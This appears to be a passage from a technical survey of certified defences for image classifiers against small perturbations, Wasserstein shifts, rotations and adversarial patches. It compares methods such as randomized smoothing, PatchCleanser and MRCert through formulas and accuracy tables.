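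That reply is right about the mathematics, but Cullen and colleagues worry more about what users will believe. A company told its model has "guaranteed" robustness may decide it needs no other protection, and they warn that certificates can then be security theatre. They think that in practice only the absence of a certificate is a reliable signal. Even that signal is noisy, since the smoothed ImageNet network of Cohen and colleagues failed to give a correct, certified answer at a radius of 1.0 for 63% of ordinary test images.

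A published radius can also help an attacker, who can skip every image closer than R in the search because they all get the same label. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted users to see the certificates.

On balance, an L2 or L-infinity certificate is useful when something else limits the attacker to small changes, such as a system that checks each submitted image against a trusted copy. Without such a limit, a certificate is poor evidence that the label is correct.

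### Better certificates for small changes

Certified accuracy against small changes has improved a good deal, partly through a third method, which limits how fast the network's output can change. If the predicted class's lead over each rival can change by at most K per unit of L2 distance, and the smallest lead is m, then no change shorter than m/K can overturn the prediction. The bound K is called a Lipschitz constant. Designers keep it small by using layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. Unlike smoothing, this method needs no noisy copies, and its certificate holds with certainty.

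Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built such networks with up to two billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, their best network, trained with extra images from a diffusion model, was 92.7% accurate on unaltered images. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 (0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42). On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 41.2% at 0.14. A separate network trained for a radius of 1.0 reached 22.4% at that radius, compared with 37% for smoothing in 2019, though smoothing's certificates have a small chance of being wrong.

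Smoothing has improved as well. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, at least two percentage points above the methods it was compared with. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) finds that diffusion-based methods still lead on ImageNet, but its own method is 9 to 12 times faster.

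Increasing the certified radii of correct predictions doesn't necessarily shrink those of wrong ones. Ghiasi and colleagues repeated their attack on an adversarially trained smoothed CIFAR-10 network, using 40% of the earlier images. At σ = 0.5, natural images had an average radius of 0.60, up from 0.47 on the ordinary smoothed network, while attacked images averaged 0.65 on both. In all their tests, attacked images got larger certificates as σ rose, so adding more noise doesn't remove the problem.

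A defender needs a proof about a different set of images to cover patches or shifted brightness. Cohen and colleagues suspected that voting over copies of an image with other kinds of noise would give guarantees for other sets of changes.

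## Can a classifier be certified against Wasserstein perturbations?

A certificate against Wasserstein perturbations, which move brightness between pixels, must guarantee that the classifier's prediction stays the same for every image within a stated Wasserstein distance of the original. Wong and colleagues proposed this threat model in 2019 and tried to extend existing certification methods to it, but ran into an obstacle. Another group got around it later that year, but only for very small distances.

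### Why ranges of pixel values fail

Interval bound propagation starts from the range of values that each pixel can take. These ranges are narrow under an L-infinity limit of 8/255. They can be wider under a Wasserstein limit, which restricts the total movement of pixel mass, because an attacker can concentrate all of that movement on one pixel.

In a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels, an average pixel holds 1/1,024 of the brightness, so moving all of it to a neighbouring pixel changes the picture by a Wasserstein distance of about 0.001. If the picture is mid-grey on average, turning a black pixel white with brightness from its neighbours takes a distance of about 0.002. A budget of 0.1 is far larger than either, so each pixel on its own can take any value from 0 to 1. Together, those ranges allow every possible picture, so a network could pass a test based on them only by giving every picture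 the same label.

Reducing the budget doesn't fix the method. At a budget of 0.0002, a mid-grey pixel can still lose about a fifth of its brightness, or 26 steps out of 255, which is about three times the usual L-infinity limit.

The ranges are so wide because interval arithmetic bounds each pixel separately, even though brightness leaving one pixel must arrive at another. Suppose a unit adds up all 1,024 pixel values. Moving brightness between pixels cannot change its output, but interval arithmetic puts the output anywhere between 0 and 1,024.

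Wong and colleagues found that a simplified version of their projected Sinkhorn algorithm can compute the largest value a linear function reaches over a Wasserstein ball, which some certification methods require. But those methods also rely on ranges of possible inputs to the units that replace negative values with zero (ReLUs). Wong and colleagues left open whether an efficient method could work without these ranges.

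### Describing a change as flows

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, avoided ranges by using randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the image. Their main idea was to add the noise to movements of brightness between pixels instead of to pixel values.

They describe a change to a picture as a list of flows, δ, with one number for each pair of neighbouring pixels. The number gives the net brightness that passes from one pixel to the other, and a negative number means that it goes the other way. The new value of a pixel is its old value, plus what flows in from above and from the left, minus what flows out below and to the right:

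$$\Delta(x,\delta)_{i,j}=x_{i,j}+\delta^{\text{vert}}_{i-1,j}-\delta^{\text{vert}}_{i,j}+\delta^{\text{horiz}}_{i,j-1}-\delta^{\text{horiz}}_{i,j}$$

Each flow between neighboring pixels is subtracted from one and added to the other, so the total brightness never changes. A 28-by-28-pixel MNIST digit needs 1,512 flows, while a full transport plan for it has 614,656 entries.

In a single row of pixels, the flows follow directly from the two pictures. Whatever brightness the pixels to the left of a boundary gain or lose must cross that boundary, so the flow between pixel i and pixel i + 1 is the difference between two running totals:

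$$\delta_i=\sum_{j\le i}x_j-\sum_{j\le i}x'_j$$

In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the absolute values of these differences, so it equals the total flow, the L1 norm of δ.

The defender can therefore replace each picture with a list of the flows that turn a fixed reference row into that picture. The reference row has all its brightness in the first pixel, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The flows for the row (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) are (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0). If that row is shifted one pixel to the right, the flows become (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). The two lists differ by 0.5 in two places, so their L1 distance is 1.0, which is also the Wasserstein distance between the pictures. A certificate against L1 changes to the list is therefore also a certificate against Wasserstein changes to the picture.

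Pictures with two dimensions are slightly harder because brightness can take different routes, or even travel in a loop and change nothing. Many lists of flows then lead to the same picture. Levine and Feizi prove that the shortest list still gives the distance:

$$\mathcal{W}(x,x')=\min_{\delta:\,x'=\Delta(x,\delta)}\|\delta\|_1$$

No list can have a smaller total than the distance, because each list is a way to move the brightness. The transport plan with the smallest total can also be split into one-pixel steps without increasing that total, as long as distance is measured along rows and columns. So if an altered picture is within distance ρ of the original, at least one of its lists is within L1 distance ρ of the original's list. One such list is enough for the proof, because the vote depends only on the picture, not on which list describes it.

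### The certified radius

The defender adds independent Laplace noise with standard deviation σ to every flow, has the network classify each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The density of Laplace noise falls exponentially on either side of zero, so shifting the noise by t changes its density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\sqrt2\,|t|/\sigma}$. With many flows, these factors multiply, so the bound depends on the sum of the absolute shifts, which is their L1 norm.

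If the attacker moves the picture by a distance of ρ, the winning label's share of the vote can shrink by a factor of at most $e^{\sqrt2\rho/\sigma}$, and a rival's share can grow by at most the same factor. The prediction is therefore safe if

$$\bar f_i(x)\ \ge\ e^{2\sqrt2\,\rho/\sigma}\ \max_{i'\ne i}\bar f_{i'}(x)$$

where $\bar f_i(x)$ is the share of noisy copies that get label i. This is an existing L1 certificate, published by Lecuyer and colleagues, applied to flows.

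Two adjustments make it comparable with the attacks. Wong and colleagues measured distance in a straight line, which can be shorter than the route along rows and columns by a factor of up to √2, so the radius has to shrink by that factor. Levine and Feizi also assume that all the remaining votes go to one rival. If the winning label has a share p, the certified radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{4}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

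With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.95, this gives 0.0025 × 2.94, or about 0.007. Wong and colleagues attacked networks at a radius of 0.1, more than 13 times as large.

More noise raises the radius for a given p, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p. The number of copies also limits the radius. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 copies and 95% confidence. Even if every copy gets the same label, they can conclude only that p is at least 99.97%, which caps the radius at about 2.0σ. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap only to 2.6σ.

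### Results on digits and small photographs

Levine and Feizi report the median certified radius, the largest radius at which at least half of the test pictures are both classified correctly and certified. They compare their method with a simpler one that adds Laplace noise to the pixels. The simpler method gives an L1 certificate. Moving brightness takes it from one pixel and adds it to another, so the L1 distance between the original and changed pictures is at most twice the Wasserstein distance. An L1 certificate therefore also covers a Wasserstein ball of half its radius. The table gives the results on MNIST.

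| Noise σ | Accuracy, noise on flows | Median radius | Accuracy, noise on pixels | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 | 61.4% | 0 |

The best radius for flow noise is more than twice the best for pixel noise. The formulas account for a factor of √2, and the rest of the gain comes from the network, which classifies pictures more accurately when the noise is on the flows. At σ = 0.01, it labels 95.0% of single noisy copies correctly with flow noise and 89.3% with pixel noise.

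Levine and Feizi explain this with a square of k by k pixels whose total brightness matters to the network, for example because it shows whether a stroke of the digit passes through there. Independent noise on each pixel gives the total a variance of k²σ². With noise on the flows, the variance is 4kσ², because flows inside the square leave the total unchanged and only the 4k flows across its edge affect it. For a square of 10 by 10 pixels, that is 40σ² instead of 100σ². For squares smaller than 4 by 4, noise on the flows gives the larger variance, so the explanation depends on the network using fairly large regions.

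A typical MNIST digit has about as much total brightness as 100 white pixels. The best median radius, 0.0132, therefore only covers perturbations that move little more than one white pixel's worth of brightness by one pixel.

On CIFAR-10 the certificates are far smaller. The best median radius was 0.000223, at σ = 0.0002, with 77.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures, compared with about 95% for ordinary training. In a uniformly mid-grey picture, an attacker would exceed this radius by moving one pixel's value in a single colour channel to the next pixel. The exact attack of Wu and colleagues reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005, 22 times the certified radius.

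At the lowest noise levels on both data sets, the median radius equaled the cap set by the number of copies. More copies would therefore increase these medians, but not enough to change the comparison with attacks.

### How much more does the defence withstand in practice?

Levine and Feizi also ran Wong and colleagues' attack against the smoothed networks. On MNIST, the smoothed networks were more robust than an ordinary network, a network that first converts each image to pure black and white, and a network with L-infinity certificates. Adversarial training was more robust than smoothing against large perturbations. On CIFAR-10, smoothing was again more robust than an ordinary network but less robust than adversarial training.

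The median budget at which the attack succeeded on MNIST was about a hundred times the median certified radius. Levine and Feizi saw this gap as a reason to seek both better certificates and better attacks. Much of the gap probably arose because the attack, projected Sinkhorn, left most of its budget unused. A network could therefore withstand an attack with a large nominal budget without being robust to changes of that size. Nobody seems to have tested the smoothed networks against the stronger attacks, so their empirical robustness is uncertain, but the certified radius holds against any attack.

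The certificate doesn't cover dimming, so it doesn't apply to the dimmed digits of Hu and colleagues. The theorem assumes pictures scaled to a total brightness of 1, and the colour version requires each channel to keep its total brightness. A defender could fix this by scaling every picture to the same total before classifying it, since a uniformly dimmed copy would then be identical to the original apart from rounding. Rescaling would not help with a shadow over half the picture, because the shadow would then amount to moving brightness from one half to the other, at a distance far beyond the certified radius.

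### Heartbeat recordings

A heartbeat recording is a single row of values, so its flows are unique and the √2 adjustment doesn't weaken the certificate. Wang and colleagues tried Wasserstein smoothing on such recordings and still got weak results. They tested the smoothed network on recordings altered by their attack that the undefended networks had all misclassified. It classified some of them correctly when the altered recording was very close to the original. Beyond a distance of about 0.06, smoothing helped little, although at that distance the altered recording still looked nearly the same as the original. Under one attack setting, the gain was very small at every distance.

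The certified accuracy they report is harder to trust. It reaches 100% at radii below 0.01, which is higher than the ordinary accuracy of any of their networks on the three data sets they discuss, so they may have counted only recordings the network already classified correctly. It also stops falling beyond a radius of 0.1, but with σ = 0.01 and 100 noisy copies, a calculation that allowed for sampling error at 95% confidence could not certify any radius above about 0.012. The plateau probably comes from recordings on which the average over the copies was so close to 1 that the condition held for every radius.

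### A certificate without noise

*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) uses the flows without the vote. Applying flows to a reference picture is a linear operation plus a constant, and so is the first layer of most networks. The defender can therefore merge the two into a new first layer that takes flows as input, and run any existing L1 verifier on the modified network.

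In the merged layer, the weight on each flow is the difference between the original weights of the two pixels it connects. A budget of ε can therefore change a first-layer unit's output by at most ε times the largest difference between neighbouring weights. For the unit that sums all the pixels, every difference is zero, so the bound is correctly zero. The obstacle that Wong and colleagues described arises only when a defender converts the budget into pixel ranges before the first layer, and ordinary ranges are usable after that layer.

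The L1 ball in the space of flows also includes flows that would give some pixels negative brightness. Wegel and colleagues exclude these with extra linear constraints, which made the certified radius about 1.6 times larger in a test on a linear classifier. The choice of reference picture affected the radius for individual images but hardly changed the average, so they tried six references and kept the largest certificate for each image.

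On 100 MNIST digits and a three-layer network, Wegel and colleagues' certified radius was about four times that of Levine and Feizi's smoothing. That would be around 0.05, half the radius at which the exact attack reduces an ordinary MNIST network to 63.4% accuracy. Part of the gain may come from a difference in units, because Wegel and colleagues measure distance along rows and columns, while Levine and Feizi's published radii use straight-line distance. If nobody converted the radii, the real factor could be as low as 2.8.

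The certificate holds with certainty, unlike one from sampling. However, its verifier works poorly on deep networks, while smoothing works the same way at any depth. The strongest Wasserstein certificates so far appear to be these two, with a radius of a few hundredths for a small network on digits and about 0.0002 for CIFAR-10. There seems to be no published result for ImageNet.

### Certifying rotations and other named changes

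Wong and colleagues wanted their threat model to include shifts and rotations, but none of these certificates comes close to covering them. Shifting a whole image by one pixel can move it a Wasserstein distance of up to 1.0, about 4,500 times the median certified radius on CIFAR-10. A defender who cares about rotation does much better to certify against rotation directly, because the proof then has to cover only a range of angles instead of every possible rearrangement of pixel mass.

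*Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*, or *TSS* (2020), extends smoothing to brightness changes, rotation and scaling. The defender randomly varies the brightness of the copies. Two brightness changes in a row make another brightness change, so a proof like the one for Gaussian noise works. Two rotations in a row don't make exactly one rotation, because each blends neighbouring pixels. For rotation and scaling, the method instead checks many closely spaced settings and adds noise to the pixels to cover the small differences between them.

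| Change | Data set | Certified accuracy | Ordinary network under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 10° | CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 65.4% |
| Scaling up to 30% | CIFAR-10 | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| Scaling up to 30% | ImageNet | 26.4% | 49.8% |
| Brightness up to 40% | ImageNet | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Contrast and brightness, each up to 40% | ImageNet | 61.4% | 0.0% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy was also 30.4% for rotations of up to 30 degrees. The last two rows cover much of what the Wasserstein certificate leaves out, though not a thirtyfold dimming. For scaling on ImageNet, the certified network had 36.4% accuracy under an adaptive attack, which was lower than an ordinary network's, so the ordinary network would have been the better choice for someone who cared only about known attacks.

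The other approach calculates bounds through the network, as interval propagation does, but keeps track of the angle. As a picture rotates, each pixel's value follows a curve. DeepG, the method that introduced this approach, takes the pixel's value at sampled angles and fits one straight line just below these values and another just above. The curve might still cross a line between samples, so DeepG works out how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change. If the gap can shrink by at most 0.05 per degree and no angle is more than one degree from a sample, moving the lower line down by 0.05 keeps it from crossing the curve. Because every pixel's bounds depend on the same angle, the proof no longer has to allow for pixels rotating separately. On CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, DeepG certified 62.5% of pictures, while plain intervals certified 20.2%.

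These bounds have no sampling error in the final guarantee, which matters to industries that need certainty. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, replaced DeepG's slow step-by-step searches with formulas that run on graphics processors. They report speedups of up to 526 times with equivalent precision. They intend the method for a network that finds the runway as an aircraft lands.

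A real camera also moves in three dimensions, so a flat sign or runway changes shape in the picture as well as turning. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the line method to these changes of perspective. They assume that the scene is flat, that nothing blocks the view and that the lens distortion is known. If the camera only turns on the spot, the scene doesn't have to be flat.

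Durand and colleagues tried their method on networks from VNN-COMP, a benchmark for verification tools, and found that some were systematically weak against changes of perspective. They also report that a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible was vulnerable to camera motion. An uncertified image may still be safe, because the bounds are wider than the true range of pixel values.

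## Can a classifier be certified against patches?

A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so the patched picture can lie far outside the L2 balls that can be certified with Gaussian noise. But a patch of 32 by 32 pixels leaves 98% of a 224 by 224 picture unchanged. If a classifier processes many parts of the picture separately, most of those parts will be clean wherever the patch is. To prove that such a classifier is robust, a defender has to count how many parts a patch can reach, but doesn't have to limit how much it changes the pixels there.

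### Voting over strips

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, blank out all of a picture except one vertical strip and have a network classify what remains. They repeat this for every position of the strip, including those where it runs off the right edge and continues at the left, so a picture 224 pixels wide gives 224 strips. The final label is the one the network predicts for the most strips. They train the network on strips and mark the blanked pixels with a special value so that the network can tell them apart from black ones.

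A patch m pixels wide touches a strip of width s only if the strip starts inside the patch or at most s − 1 pixels to its left. That makes m + s − 1 strips, and the attacker controls no other votes. In the worst case, all of these strips had voted for the winner and now vote for a rival, so each one shortens the winner's lead by two. The winning label c is therefore safe if, for every other label c′,

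$$n_c\ \ge\ n_{c'}+2(m+s-1)$$

where n is the number of votes. (It needs one vote more against a rival that would win a tie.) With a patch of 42 pixels and strips of 25, the patch touches at most 66 strips, so the winner has to lead by 132 votes. If every strip voted once and only two labels got any votes, the winner would need 178 of the 224.

Levine and Feizi let a strip vote for every label whose score passes a threshold, so a strip can cast several votes or none. The threshold made little difference on CIFAR-10 but a large one on MNIST, where many strips are entirely black. Against patches of 5 by 5 pixels, their best certified accuracy on MNIST was 53.2% with the threshold and 22.2% when every strip cast exactly one vote.

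Their method grew out of a defence against L0 attacks that shows the network a random scatter of pixels. Scattered pixels work badly against patches because they are more likely than a block of pixels to include part of the patch. In an 8 by 8 pixel image with a 3 by 3 patch, four scattered pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, while a 2 by 2 block does so 25% of the time. Against 5 by 5 pixel patches on CIFAR-10, scattered pixels gave a certified accuracy of at most 13%, and strips gave 58%.

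Strips also remove the need for sampling. There are too many ways to scatter pixels to try them all, but a network can classify all 224 strips, so the certificate holds with certainty. A certificate from Gaussian noise has a small chance of being wrong. Counting every strip instead of sampling raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about seven percentage points.

On ImageNet, against patches of 42 by 42 pixels, strip voting classified 44.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and certified 13.9%. The low clean accuracy is unsurprising, since a 25-pixel strip shows only 11% of the picture. Wider strips would show more, but the patch would touch more of them.

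### Small views inside one network

Strip voting needs 224 predictions for each picture. PatchGuard, by Xiang and colleagues, gets its separate views from a single pass through one network. Each position on that network's internal grid takes input from only a small square of the picture, whereas a position in ResNet-50 can take input from the whole picture. If the squares are 17 pixels wide and neighbouring squares start 8 pixels apart, a patch 32 pixels wide reaches at most (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 positions in each direction, or 36 of the nearly 700 on the grid.

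That isn't enough, because one corrupted position can still contribute an enormous score. For each label, PatchGuard therefore finds the window of positions with the most evidence for that label and leaves it out of the total. The window is as large as the area a patch could affect. If a patch adds a huge score for "toaster", the removed window holds at least as much "toaster" evidence as the patch's own window, so what remains can't exceed the "toaster" evidence in the clean part of the picture.

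The defender also has to allow for damage to the correct label. In the worst case, the patch wipes out the evidence for that label in its own window, and PatchGuard then removes the window with the strongest remaining evidence. Negative scores count as zero, which limits how far the patch can lower a label's total. If the correct label still scores highest in this worst case for every position of the patch, the picture is certified.

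On ImageNet, PatchGuard reached 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels (about 32 by 32). Strip voting reached 44.4% and 14.0% against the same patch. Both lose clean accuracy because the network has to recognise an object from fragments.

### Hiding the patch instead

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) takes the opposite approach, hiding a small part of the picture and showing an ordinary network the rest. If the mask hides the whole patch, the network receives only clean pixels and will probably be right. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so they try masks in many places. Most of those masks miss the patch, so it is hard to know which prediction to trust.

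The masks must cover every possible patch, which means that any patch of the allowed size, anywhere in the picture, lies wholly inside at least one mask. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the step between masks and the width of each mask are

$$s=\Big\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\Big\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1$$

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, PatchCleanser's step is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 along each axis, which makes 6 × 6 = 36 masks.

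1. Classify the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each masked copy whose label differs from the most common one. Add each of the 36 masks to that copy as a second mask, and classify the results. If all 36 labels agree, return that label. If they don't, discard the copy and try the next.
3. If no copy passes, return the most common label from step 1.

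Suppose a network returns "banana" for a clean picture of a banana under every single mask and every pair of masks. PatchCleanser will then return "banana" for every patched version of that picture. The proof relies on one mask, M, that hides the whole patch. Under M, the patched and clean pictures are identical, so the network returns "banana", with or without a second mask.

- Step 1 can't return a wrong label. The copy under M has the label "banana", so the labels can only agree on "banana".
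- Step 2 can't return a wrong label. Suppose another mask misses the patch and that copy has the label "toaster". One of the 36 second masks is M, which hides the patch and brings back "banana", so the 36 labels don't agree on "toaster" and PatchCleanser discards the copy.
- Step 3 can't return a wrong label. If "toaster" had been the most common label in step 1, the copy under M would have been one of those that disagreed with it. That copy gives "banana" under every second mask, so step 2 would already have returned "banana".

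This argument does not depend on the network's design or on how the attacker made the patch. The defender can therefore use the best classifier available, and the guarantee holds against white-box attackers who know the full defence.

Certifying one picture means trying every pair of masks. Order doesn't matter, so there are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 single masks, or 666 predictions. Researchers do this only when they measure certified accuracy on labelled pictures. In everyday use, a clean picture usually takes 36 predictions, plus 36 more for each masked copy whose prediction disagrees with the rest. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, PatchCleanser took 0.67 seconds per picture, compared with 0.04 for PatchGuard and 4.7 for strip voting.

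The table gives their results on ImageNet for a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, placed anywhere in the picture.

| Defence | What the network sees at once | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip voting | One narrow strip | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | One small square for each grid position | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a ResNet | All but one or two masked squares | 81.6% | 53.0% |
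| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | All but one or two masked squares | 83.9% | 62.1% |

The same transformer without a defence was 84.8% accurate, so PatchCleanser barely reduces accuracy on clean pictures. Its certified accuracy is higher than the clean accuracy of any earlier certified defence in the comparison.

### The gap between clean and certified accuracy

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is still nearly 22 points below its clean accuracy. About a quarter of the pictures it classifies correctly have no certificate, mainly because the test is so strict. A picture loses its certificate if the network mislabels even one of the 666 masked copies. Two masks of 64 by 64 pixels can hide 16% of the picture, and a small object may disappear behind just one. If the network were right 99.9% of the time on each masked copy and its errors were independent, only 51% of pictures would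 pass. More pass in practice because errors cluster on the same difficult pictures.

A picture without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the two masks that cause certification to fail may be nowhere near any patch that an attacker could make work. The accuracy under the best possible attack therefore lies between 62.1% and 83.9%, and the proof can't narrow that range.

A defender can shrink the gap by using more and smaller masks, but this requires more predictions. With four masks for a 32-pixel patch, each mask would have to be 128 pixels wide and hide a third of the picture. The fastest version that Xiang and colleagues report took 0.08 seconds per picture and still had 82.7% clean accuracy, but only 44.3% certified accuracy.

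### Warning about an attack without recovering the label

PatchCleanser offers certified recovery, which guarantees the right label for every patched version of a certified picture. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee, under which the network may mislabel a patched picture as long as the defence gives a warning whenever that happens.

Detection needs only one round of masks. The defence raises a warning if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked picture. A clean picture is certified if the network labels it correctly under all 36 single masks. If a patch then makes the network return "toaster", the copy under M still gets the label "banana", and the disagreement triggers the warning.

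This takes 36 predictions instead of 666, and more pictures pass. Xiang and colleagues tested Minority Reports, an earlier detection method, with the same masks, and its certified accuracy reached 74.3%. When they tuned it to raise fewer false alarms, with clean accuracy of about 84%, its certified accuracy fell to around 60%, about the same as PatchCleanser's.

The warning is useful only if something can respond to it. At an airport checkpoint, a guard can examine the bag, but a driverless car has nobody to hand the decision to. An attacker who can't make the car misread a sign may settle for making it raise an alarm at every sign.

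Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, tried to certify the pictures that fail the one-mask test. Suppose the network labels a clean picture of a banana correctly under 35 masks but returns "toaster" under the other one. An attacker could put a patch where that mask would hide it and make the other 35 masked copies return "toaster" too. All the labels would then agree, so there would be no warning.

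HiCert adds a check on the network's confidence. It warns if the labels disagree or if any masked copy has low confidence. A clean picture is certified if every masked copy has either the correct label or a wrong label with low confidence. The attacker can't change the copy whose mask hides the patch, so if the patch makes the network mislabel the picture, that copy triggers a warning, either because its correct label disagrees with the wrong one or because its confidence is low.

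HiCert can certify images that the network misclassifies even without a patch. Some earlier detectors guarantee a warning only when a patch changes the network's answer. If the network already mistakes a cliff sign for one that lifts the speed limit, an attacker can keep that answer and use a patch only to suppress the detector's warning. For an image it certifies, HiCert guarantees a warning on every patched version that the network mislabels, including those where the patch leaves the wrong answer unchanged.

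Zhou and colleagues report that, on ImageNet with a 2% patch, HiCert cut the gap between clean and certified accuracy to 0.1 points, from 9.1 points for the best earlier detector. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a detector is useful because, as they acknowledge, a detector that warned about every picture would certify all of them. Raising the confidence threshold makes a detector warn about more pictures, so the rate of false alarms on clean pictures matters as much as the gap.

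### Can one round of masks recover the label?

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim to recover the label without PatchCleanser's second round. They arrange the masks so that several of them, usually six, each completely hide any given patch. CertMask classifies the picture once under each mask. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that label, assuming it came from the six copies with the patch hidden. Otherwise it returns the most common label. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, they report 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy, the latter 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

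The certified figure is probably not a guarantee of recovery. Lyu and colleagues prove four theorems about when a mask covers a patch and how many masks are needed for a given level of coverage. None of the theorems shows that the vote returns the correct label, and an attacker could make it fail. Suppose the six clean copies return "banana". The attacker designs the patch so that one more copy also returns "banana" and all the rest return "toaster". "Banana" now appears seven times instead of six, so CertMask falls back on the most common label and returns "toaster". Such precise control might be hard to achieve, but a certificate has to hold even against an attacker who achieves it.

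Their own results suggest that the 75.5% measures detection rather than recovery. In a test with a 3% patch, certified accuracy was highest, at 78.6%, when they designed the masks to cover each patch position only once, and it was 74.0% with sixfold coverage. With single coverage, an attacker can confuse the vote by making some wrong label appear just once, so certified recovery should have been poor. The pattern makes more sense if the test checked only that the network classifies the clean picture correctly under every single mask, which would prove detection. The 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for detection.

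The time saving is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues compare one round of n masks with PatchCleanser's worst case of n² predictions, but n differs between the two methods. For a 2% patch, they use masks 48 pixels wide, and their formula requires 42 positions across and 28 down, or 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser needs only 666 predictions to certify a picture, and usually 36 to classify one.

### Pictures that may already have a patch

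Everything so far starts from a clean picture with a known label. Xiang and colleagues say that PatchCleanser's certified accuracy estimates how well it will perform in use, and that they don't aim to guarantee the result for any individual picture in the wild. But someone running the system receives a picture that may or may not contain a patch, and wants to know whether to trust the label the system gives it.

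A certificate computed for the received picture can help for the same reason an L2 certificate can. If the defence provably returns the same label for every picture that differs from the received one by a single patch, those pictures include the clean one, so the attack has not changed the label. The idea comes from earlier work by Yatsura and colleagues on models that label every pixel.

PatchCleanser can't issue such a certificate when a patch has fooled the network. The test requires the network to give the received picture the same label under every pair of masks as under none. It always fails here because the mask that hides the patch brings back the original label. Strip voting can in principle certify a patched picture, because the original label may still win by a wide margin. But the winner's lead on the clean picture has to be twice as large to guarantee this for every patched version.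 In the ImageNet example, the lead would need to be 264 votes, and there are only 224 strips.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solved this for masks by using up to four at once. It first checks whether every pair of masks leaves the label unchanged. If so, it treats the picture as clean and returns the label. If not, it looks for a single mask after which any two further masks leave the label unchanged. Such a mask has presumably hidden the patch, so MRCert returns the label predicted with that mask. If no single mask passes, MRCert looks for a pair of masks that passes the same test, in case the picture contains two patches.

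To certify a picture that already has one patch, MRCert must show that adding a second wouldn't change its answer. It looks for a first mask after which any three further masks leave the label unchanged. If a clean picture keeps its correct label under every combination of four masks, the picture and all its patched versions are certain to pass this test. Zhou and colleagues call such a picture round-trip certified. The table gives results on ImageNet. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and VOT is a recent voting method.

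| Patch | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 pixels | VOT | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 by 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| 16 by 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 by 32 pixels | VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 by 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| 32 by 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

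MRCert's ordinary certified accuracy at 32 pixels is 14 points lower than PatchCURE's, because its stronger guarantee requires checking more masks at once. The round-trip figure of 15.6% is also low, but it is a lower bound, and the real attacks that Zhou and colleagues ran did less damage than the worst case. They patched 500 ImageNet pictures and looked at those that fooled the undefended network. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of them with 16-pixel patches and 24.8% with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE couldn't certify any of them, although it recovered the correct label more often than MRCert. With 32-pixel patches, it was right on 62.2% of all 500 pictures, compared with 49.0% for MRCert.

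As with an L2 certificate, the label may still be wrong, because the network may already have mistaken the clean picture for something else.

### When the assumptions fail

All of these proofs assume a limit on the patch's size. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) calls estimating that size the main challenge for a defender who knows nothing about the patch. A masking defence chooses its masks based on the estimate, and an estimate one pixel too small voids the proof. In the example above, the first mask covers pixels 0 to 63 and the second covers 33 to 96. Neither fully covers a 33-pixel patch running from pixel 32 to pixel 64, so the network may still classify the image correctly, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

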